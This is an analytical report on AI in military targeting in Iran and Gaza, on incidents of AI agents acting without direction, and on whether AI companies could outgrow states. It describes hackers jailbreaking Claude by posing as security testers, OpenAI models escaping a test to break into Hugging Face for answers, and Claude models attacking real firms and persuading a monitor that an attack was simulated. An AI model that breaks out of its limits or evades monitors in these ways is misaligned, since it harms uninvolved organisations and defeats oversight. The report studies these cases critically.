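On the first day of the war, an American missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A letter from 25 senators puts it at 175 or more, including about 120 children (U.S. Senate, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, a total of 182. No complete list of the dead is public, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes the uncertainty to the Pentagon's silence and the Iranian government's political use of the attack. If the senators' figure is right, no American military action had killed as many civilians in a single incident since 1991.

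The letters from Kaine and the other senators, which rely largely on press reports, explain how a school came to be a target. In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noted that the site, a former naval facility, seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a digital tool that did not send data to the database the military uses to build its target lists. Other staff reviewed the site several more times and left the database unchanged, so the school remained listed as a valid military target. Before the strike, the system reportedly displayed warnings that the intelligence was old, and people ignored them for "expediency".

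On this account, no AI model found the school and mistook it for a base. The error was at least several years old, and Claude became part of Maven only in late 2024. According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". Former military officers and people familiar with the campaign said the same in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

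RUSI agrees that the error was human, but considers it almost certain that AI tools helped to track the target, model the strike or choose the weapon. Klare also describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate supervision. This doesn't necessarily contradict the senators' account, because software could have taken an old entry from the database and ranked it high enough to be struck on the first day. Whether it did so is probably the most important open question about AI's part in the strike.

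Critics reply that AI can make human errors more damaging. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" when people rely on the machine's output. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors when it merely copies existing military tasks.

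Lewis's point holds even if the software works perfectly. Suppose one in 500 entries in a target database is a school or a clinic. A staff that can strike 100 targets a day would hit one about every five days. A staff that can strike 1,000 would hit about two a day, even with the same quality of data and the same care taken over each target. The argument is a little weaker for Minab, because planners who believed the site was a working naval base might have chosen it even if they were striking only a few targets.

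Similar mistakes happened before Maven was in use. In Lawfare, Rebecca Crootof compares Minab with an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people in October 2015, more than a year before Project Maven began.

More software might even have saved the school. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a proposal from targeting experts to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. Maven is meant to connect scattered data, but nobody had connected the 2019 note. Still, if staff had already ignored warnings about old intelligence, they might have ignored another one. The reports, if accurate, suggest that people trusted wrong information in the database and ignored correct warnings, the two opposite mistakes that the experiments were meant to measure.

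Political decisions had weakened the checks against harming civilians. Soon after becoming Defense Secretary in 2025, Pete Hegseth dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026). Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, an official told The Intercept.

The Pentagon has still not published its findings. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), the first two stages of a damage assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week, but a third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. A separate investigation gave its findings to Central Command in April. An American official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years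 and involved several layers of possible missteps. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections.

The report was still unreleased on 26 November, when O'Connor's summary of the leaks listed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as causes. This account is less favourable to the technology than the one officials gave in March, but without the report outsiders cannot judge how much weight the investigators gave each cause. The broadcaster WOKV reported that senators of both parties have drafted a provision that would stop Hegseth from spending more than a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon hands over this and other investigations.

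### Lavender and Gospel

Testimony from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, describes how long officers looked at each target. Journalists have described two Israeli systems. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the fighting of May 2021 its new system produced 100 in a day.

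In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that, according to six unnamed intelligence officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Commanders approved wide use of the list even though an earlier check of a sample had suggested that about a tenth of the names were wrong. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

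The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Twenty seconds is too short to catch a subtle mistake, and the figure got much attention. The officers also said that the number of names kept changing with the threshold their superiors set for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Suppose, with invented figures, that software scores everyone from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 90, it marks 10,000 people, of whom 500 are civilians, an error rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds another 10,000 people, of whom 3,000 are civilians, which raises the overall error rate to 17.5% without any change to the model.

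Commanders, rather than a model, also set the limit on how many civilians a strike could endanger. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, when the limit in earlier wars had usually been far lower. The higher limit applied even when Lavender had identified the target correctly.

The low thresholds seem to explain more of the harm than the 20-second review does. A longer review would have helped only if the officer had other evidence to consult. An officer with the same phone records and the same low threshold might well have reached the same answer after ten minutes. The 20-second figure also comes from one officer's account and isn't an average. Still, the system and the thresholds depended on each other. Lowering the thresholds would have achieved little if people had needed months to compile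 the extra names by hand.

Lavender's errors were also harder to catch than the one at Minab. A satellite image can show a playground, and an analyst did notice that the Minab site had changed. Lavender was used to judge whether a person belonged to an armed group, which has to be inferred from behaviour and contacts and cannot be confirmed by any photograph.

### Telling the system's influence from the commanders'

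Some of what happened in Iran and Gaza can reasonably be attributed to the software. Maven and the Israeli systems let officers find and process many more targets, much faster, and influenced which options they saw first. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it is hard to see how even a few hundred people could have produced such long target lists so quickly by hand.

Commanders and politicians set the aims of each war, the bar for calling something a target and the number of civilian deaths they would accept, and they gave permission to fire. They also made the cuts to the staff who might have caught mistakes. The war on Iran shows how much depends on those choices, because the software could fill a target list but destroying the targets wasn't enough to win. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that American forces had mostly exhausted their target list, yet in late November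 Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that risked entering the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein argues that leaders mistook speed and scale for victory.

This division is less clear than it looks, because making an option easier also makes it more tempting. A commander who could strike only 100 targets a day might have chosen a narrower aim. No public record shows what commanders intended before they saw what Maven could do.

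The closest thing to the comparison test came when the Pentagon dropped Claude after a contract dispute with Anthropic. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If so, this supports the tool view, at least for the language model in Maven. But Palantir advertises its software as working with any model, so Sankar had an interest in saying this. "No operational impact" could also mean only that the service kept running, even if the new model proposed different options.

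Measuring the effect of AI as a whole is harder. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a poor guide to how the Iran campaign would have gone without AI, because it was a ground war against a different enemy with different weapons. It would be better to compare strikes within the Iran campaign that relied on AI with those that didn't, but the military may not know which were which. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation of an earlier strike, quotes a military spokesperson saying there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI. Even with good records, the comparison could mislead, because officers may turn to AI for the most urgent or difficult targets, where strikes would go wrong more often anyway.

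An exercise could help isolate Maven's effect on target selection. Two targeting cells would receive the same orders and intelligence, with a few schools and clinics hidden among the military sites, but only one cell would have Maven. The Army has already run exercises to see how few people a targeting cell needs, so it could also count how many schools each cell approves as targets.

Even the number of mistakes in the real campaign is unknown. Cooper told senators in May that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions. An official who spoke to The Intercept expected hundreds of cases from Iran and said Central Command's one remaining specialist had not yet finished the cases from Yemen.

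## Incidents in which AI systems acted with little or no human direction

Admiral Cooper said people always decided what American forces would strike in the war on Iran. AI agents have broken into computer networks with much less supervision, in several cases when no one intended to attack a real organisation. To separate the agent's role in such a case from that of the people around it, it helps to ask who set the goal, who chose the target, who did the work, and who noticed.

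### A spying campaign that people directed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group was using Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets Claude write and run software, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

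Human operators picked the targets. They also approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the final choice of data to take. Between these approvals, Claude worked alone for hours. The operators had persuaded Claude to cooperate by posing as security firm employees testing defences.

The 80–90% figure depends heavily on what counts as work. Anthropic points to the pace and number of requests, and by that measure a machine that makes several requests a second will far exceed any human. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The operator therefore accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time, but made every decision about whether to go ahead.

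Outside security researchers doubted the figure as soon as it appeared. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that it was hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude, so the figure leaves out any work the hackers did by hand or with other tools. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, describes human operators who broke the attacks into small tasks and used Claude agents to automate them.

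Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure Claude's independent influence. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations with another model or more staff, and the tools Claude ran were mostly standard and open-source. Using Claude most likely let a few people pursue many more targets at once.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must turn software flaws into working attacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers with more safeguards, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The models left their test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the exercises, and they broke in to get them, although nobody at OpenAI had told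 them to attack a real company. The research model took most of these actions.

OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal service and takes it offline. |
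| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and make the connection. |
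| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other online services, according to OpenAI (2026). Many developers build on files they download from Hugging Face, so tampering with the AI tools it hosts could have done much more damage. The company found no sign of tampering, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

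Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, and could tell that the intruder was an AI agent. But in its notice of 16 July, which Willison quotes, it said the model behind the agent was "still not known". The intruder was identified nine days after the break-in began.

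That identification was partly luck. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came from activity on its own network that was not part of the break-in. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have worked out the source itself. OpenAI concedes that some earlier signals could have triggered a faster response. In early July, the leaders of its incident response did not yet know that the agents were passing messages to one another.

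Victims of an attack normally look for whoever ordered it, but nobody ordered this one. If the target had been a military network, nine days would have been long enough for a government to blame a rival state.

Developers' safeguards also hindered the defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with American commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

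On 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that their draft is dated three days before Hugging Face's announcement.

### Four more break-ins, and a test of whether the model mattered

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, among records that the first search had missed. In all four, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise with a fictional target and told Claude that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

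Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems but stopped once it identified them as real.

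At first Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic later judged that it had trusted that reasoning too much. Its researchers edited the evidence available to Mythos 5 and reran it from points partway through the incident. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

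Anthropic also gave several models a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time. Only the model changed, so the gap of about 50 percentage points is strong evidence that the model affects how often harmful actions occur, at least in this exercise. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated, so their rate in a real network could be lower.

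The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### A false tip to the police

The cases above began with an instruction to hack something, even if only a practice target. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes incidents during more ordinary work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed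 the White House. It called the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and on 18 July one of these pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip through the site's form, written as if by someone who might know something about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

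Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. That explanation fits the bypassed restrictions better than the police tip, since no obstacle stood between the model and the form. The instructions called for made-up tasks on real pages, so careless test design seems to have contributed to the tip at least as much as the model did.

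### Who did what

| Case | Who set the goal | Who chose the target | Who did the work | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hacking group | Hacking group | Mostly Claude, by Anthropic's estimate | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, through a test | The models | The models | Hugging Face; OpenAI identified the source with its help |
| Four break-ins in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic and its partner | Claude, sometimes by mistaking a real system for a fictional one | Claude | Anthropic, searching old records |
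| UK test of Mythos 5 | AISI | Claude, outside the exercise | Claude | AISI |
| Philadelphia tip, July 2026 | Anthropic, through an open-ended task | Chance picked the page and Claude picked the action | Claude | Anthropic, weeks later |

In every case, the models were trying to complete a task people had assigned, though they found their own means and sometimes their own victims. This fits Erskine's view that current systems do not revise their aims, and it counts against reading the incidents as AI systems rebelling against their developers.

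In the espionage campaign, unlike the other incidents, the spies chose the targets themselves. If Claude had refused, they would have had to find another way to attack the same organisations. OpenAI did not want to attack Hugging Face, and a more cautious model given the same exercise might have failed the test and harmed nobody. The AI system therefore probably had more influence in the OpenAI case than in the espionage campaign.

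### How much the test conditions explain

The developers had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking, to measure their full abilities. It says its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* attributes the incidents to the faulty set-up rather than to any decision by a model to break out.

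This objection is a strong reason not to infer that an ordinary customer's chatbot is likely to start hacking, but it is a weaker defence of the models. Mythos 5 continued as the evidence that the network was real grew stronger, so a false briefing cannot explain everything it did. Developers also switch safeguards off to run tests, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove them. The Philadelphia tip required no hacking ability.

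Anthropic says the espionage campaign reached government agencies, but people had ordered it. The incidents that nobody ordered did far less known harm than the war in Iran, and the false tip never reached a detective. But the agents at Hugging Face, which were only trying to get test answers, gained administrator-level control of part of its systems, and someone with a different goal could have done far more harm with that control.

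In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Writing for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, they gave as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

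The review doesn't contradict the incident reports, because a low risk of catastrophe is compatible with many small break-ins. It will also become less reassuring as models improve, unless safeguards or training improve enough to compensate. Anthropic had itself raised this rating from "very low" to "low" in August (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

### Why nobody knows how often this happens

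One well-documented case, from July 2026, is enough to show that AI agents can break into a well-defended company without step-by-step human direction.

It is much harder to say how often they do so, because the few available rates differ widely. AISI's 9 runs out of 43 come to about one in five, though with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly 5,000 times Anthropic's. AISI gave one capable model a hacking exercise with internet access, whereas Anthropic's pool covered several models and many tasks, and included any run in which Claude could have got online. They also counted different things, since AISI's total covers unsanctioned actions and Anthropic was looking for break-ins. Neither rate applies to a company that uses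 Claude to write software or an army that uses it to plan.

Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found no further incident as serious as the four, which is useful evidence that such break-ins were rare in Anthropic's own work. But that evidence depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other copies of Claude, and in a separate test Mythos 5's reasoning convinced one monitoring system that the model's attack was only a simulation.

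Companies also decide what to look for and what to publish. OpenAI made its disclosure after the victim had gone public, and Anthropic began its search only after that disclosure. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request, which makes the cases hard for outsiders to check. METR's reviewers saw examples that were left out of the public version of Anthropic's risk report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

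Outside reviewers also work under limits. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competing developers. That assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but the same conflict arises whenever a company's safety evidence is also a trade secret.

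The resulting bias can go either way. A company that searches 481 million records and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than a rival that never searches. Companies may also gain from alarming stories, because describing a powerful hacking model advertises it. In its notice about Hugging Face, OpenAI invited security teams to apply for access to its most capable hacking models, and in its espionage report, Anthropic urged them to adopt AI for defence.

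The largest gap in the record of these incidents is probably attacks that no developer can see. Anthropic caught the spies because their requests passed through its servers. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware sends no requests to the developer, and its victims may never learn that an AI agent carried out the attack.

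## Arguments and forecasts about AI companies outgrowing states

Outsiders know about most of these incidents only because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them. Governments depend on a few companies for both AI technology and information about it, and some writers expect this dependence to grow until companies overtake states.

The political analyst Ian Bremmer made an early version of this argument in 2021, about firms such as Amazon, Google and Facebook. His own summary, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, argues that a handful of companies can now take control of societies, economies and even national security away from states. Territorial sovereignty has been the basis of relations between states since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and Bremmer thinks these companies hold "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, their equivalent of territory. But as The Week's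 *Is Big Tech its own country?* notes, he also wrote that they "face constraints on their power to act".

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, quotes a standard from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz that is more useful than size for judging whether a company has outgrown a state: an agent is powerful if it affects others more than they affect it. Reis also explains that states often rely on large companies and let them grow, instead of restraining them, because they can use the companies' technology against rivals. The United States, for example, left the internet to private firms and gained a surveillance advantage over other states. Bremmer's 2025 follow-up, which GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* introduces, likewise describes a "frightening fusion" of tech power and state power. If the two fuse, a company can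 become stronger without its government becoming weaker.

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations applies the argument to AI. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The comparison is rough because the government figure excludes military research and the private figure includes spending on much besides research. Segal thinks AI companies could set technical standards before governments do, or cut weaker states off from models and computing power during a dispute. Being cut off is a much smaller threat to the United States than to a country with no leading laboratory. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

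### Cotra's argument

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to think a company could overtake even the strongest state. Cotra expects that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that is too fast or subtle for people to notice, and eventually every army may need it to fight other armies' AI.

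If AI systems take over much of the work of building better AI systems, progress speeds up, and the better systems speed it up further, a feedback loop often called an intelligence explosion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but when progress is much faster, a lead of a few months is a much larger difference in capability. Human institutions and other companies' AI might then be unable to defend against the leader's AI, and in Cotra's example, people would have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude.

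A company in this position could supply the army and police with AI loyal to the company or its chief executive, which Cotra compares to a government run by foreign double agents. It could also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the US military. In both cases the AI does what the company wants, so the danger would remain even if researchers had solved misalignment.

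### How a three-month lead could grow

In this illustrative example, two companies progress at the same pace, with one three months ahead. Once a company's AI reaches a certain threshold, its research becomes ten times faster. The leader reaches the threshold at month 0 and the rival at month 3. The table gives each company's distance from the threshold, in months of progress at the old pace.

| Calendar month | Leader | Rival | Gap |
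|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The gap grows from 3 months' worth of progress to 30, and then stays there because both companies are moving at the new speed. It would keep growing only if the speed-up kept increasing.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of software tasks that closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) can handle, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every 5.5 months. At that rate, a three-month gap means tasks about 1.5 times as long, and a 30-month gap means tasks about 44 times as long. A 44-fold difference would be hard to dismiss, even though handling longer software tasks is not the same as military power.

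A tenfold speed-up is far above what anyone has measured. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In the example, that would turn a three-month lead into about five months' worth of progress.

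The example also assumes that the rival cannot use the leader's AI. Cotra's first remedy would change this by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. If the rival could buy the leader's model at month 0 and got the same speed-up from it, the gap would stay at three months' worth of progress. But hackers and hostile governments might buy the model too. The rule might also have forced OpenAI to choose between selling and not using the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

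The second remedy is to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train them otherwise. This would help against double agents, but a law-abiding company could still become indispensable. Cotra says both remedies need a third party to check compliance. Another possibility is to keep several companies at the same level, but a closer race leaves each less time to make its models safe.

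### Where the argument could fail

Defending against AI doesn't always require the best AI, and sometimes requires none. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that even a very intelligent attacker has no reliable way into a computer cut off from other networks, and that both sides in Ukraine use netting against drones. Hugging Face did need AI to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but an open-weight Chinese model was enough.

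Competitors also follow closely. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the public frontier. Mozilla estimates the usual lag at about four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Estimates for the same model can differ widely. According to the Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*, a US government centre judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own tests suggested about two months.

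These figures are good evidence that a company cannot keep today's capabilities to itself for long, but they don't refute Cotra's argument, because the rival in the example stays exactly three months behind and the danger comes from what the leader can do in that time. Comparisons of released models also leave out any model that a company keeps for internal use.

A company's physical dependence on states is a more serious obstacle to overpowering them, because its models need chips, electricity and buildings on some state's territory. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its restrictions, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). It had already stopped selling them to China. State control is incomplete, though. The same digest cites a Bloomberg report that advanced Nvidia chips not approved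 for export to China had turned up in data centres linked to a blacklisted company.

A government could also take control of a company before it became too powerful. One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that the executive branch might decide what the AI is trained to pursue. In that case the company would not outgrow the state, but a few officials would hold the power that Cotra fears a chief executive might have.

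A government might not act in time. Segal warns that governments may be unprepared for a dramatic breakthrough. Officials could cut off the power to a model's data centre without understanding the model, but they would need to know that something was wrong and be willing to lose the service. An army that relied on the model's developer for its own defence might hesitate to shut the model down.

Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the leading company's recipe for training an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and perhaps the model itself. Such a theft would end the company's monopoly but would do little to reassure its own government.

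### Decisive advantage and preventive war

Arguments about a large AI lead often depend on whether it would bring a decisive strategic advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that a lead of only months could be decisive. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes both.

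Unlike the Aztecs, the major powers today have nuclear weapons. To gain a decisive advantage over one of them, an attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to an acceptable level. Patell and Guest say this would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once, and they cite forthcoming work that finds a decisive advantage unlikely. Weisiger adds that a single successful nuclear strike could do intolerable harm. Even an army with much better AI would need a constant supply of drones and other equipment to replace its losses. Winning battles also doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

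*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to argue that an AI race lacks the safeguard that nuclear deterrence provides. In its nuclear case, a state considers a first strike that succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V. The attempt costs I, and a failed strike brings destruction worth D. Striking is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. With a 90% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than about 122. With a 50% chance, it must be worth more than 1,020. More destructive weapons or a better chance of retaliation therefore make peace safer. In the model's version of the AI race, the winner dominates the loser completely and a state cannot reduce the risk of global catastrophe by waiting, so the fear of catastrophe no longer gives anyone a reason to hold back. This conclusion depends mostly on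 the assumption of complete domination, which Weisiger disputes. A nuclear-armed loser would still have its missiles unless AI could find and destroy them.

Even if a decisive advantage is impossible, a rival may fear one and act first. Patell and Guest worry that foreign governments could see American AI as a threat to their survival and risk nuclear war to stop it. This might happen even if a company, rather than the government, were building the AI. Research that Patell and Guest cite on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, found that Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company could therefore endanger its country without planning to use its AI as a weapon.

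The likelihood of such a war is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and describes an attack on a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research as hard to imagine. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and argues that an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that states at risk of falling behind will consider sabotage, a less drastic option. The same paper argues that an advantage that would be decisive against countries with today's AI might not be decisive against a competitor only slightly behind.

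Patell and Guest propose that the United States make a credible promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. But a state might keep such a promise only until it no longer needed to, and its leaders or their intentions may change. The promise would be even less credible if a company controlled the AI, because rivals would have to trust both the company and the government.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

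Cotra's argument depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, so the timing of that speedup matters. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project sharply shortened their forecasts on 10 November 2026. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

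They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Arrival of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that workers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in productivity per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
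| Keep only runs of their main model that match the current 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement counts for less than it would among five independent forecasts, because the methods rely on overlapping evidence. The biggest influence was METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, which outsiders cannot fully check because of Anthropic's redactions. The speed-up also surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that their timelines had barely changed, and even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

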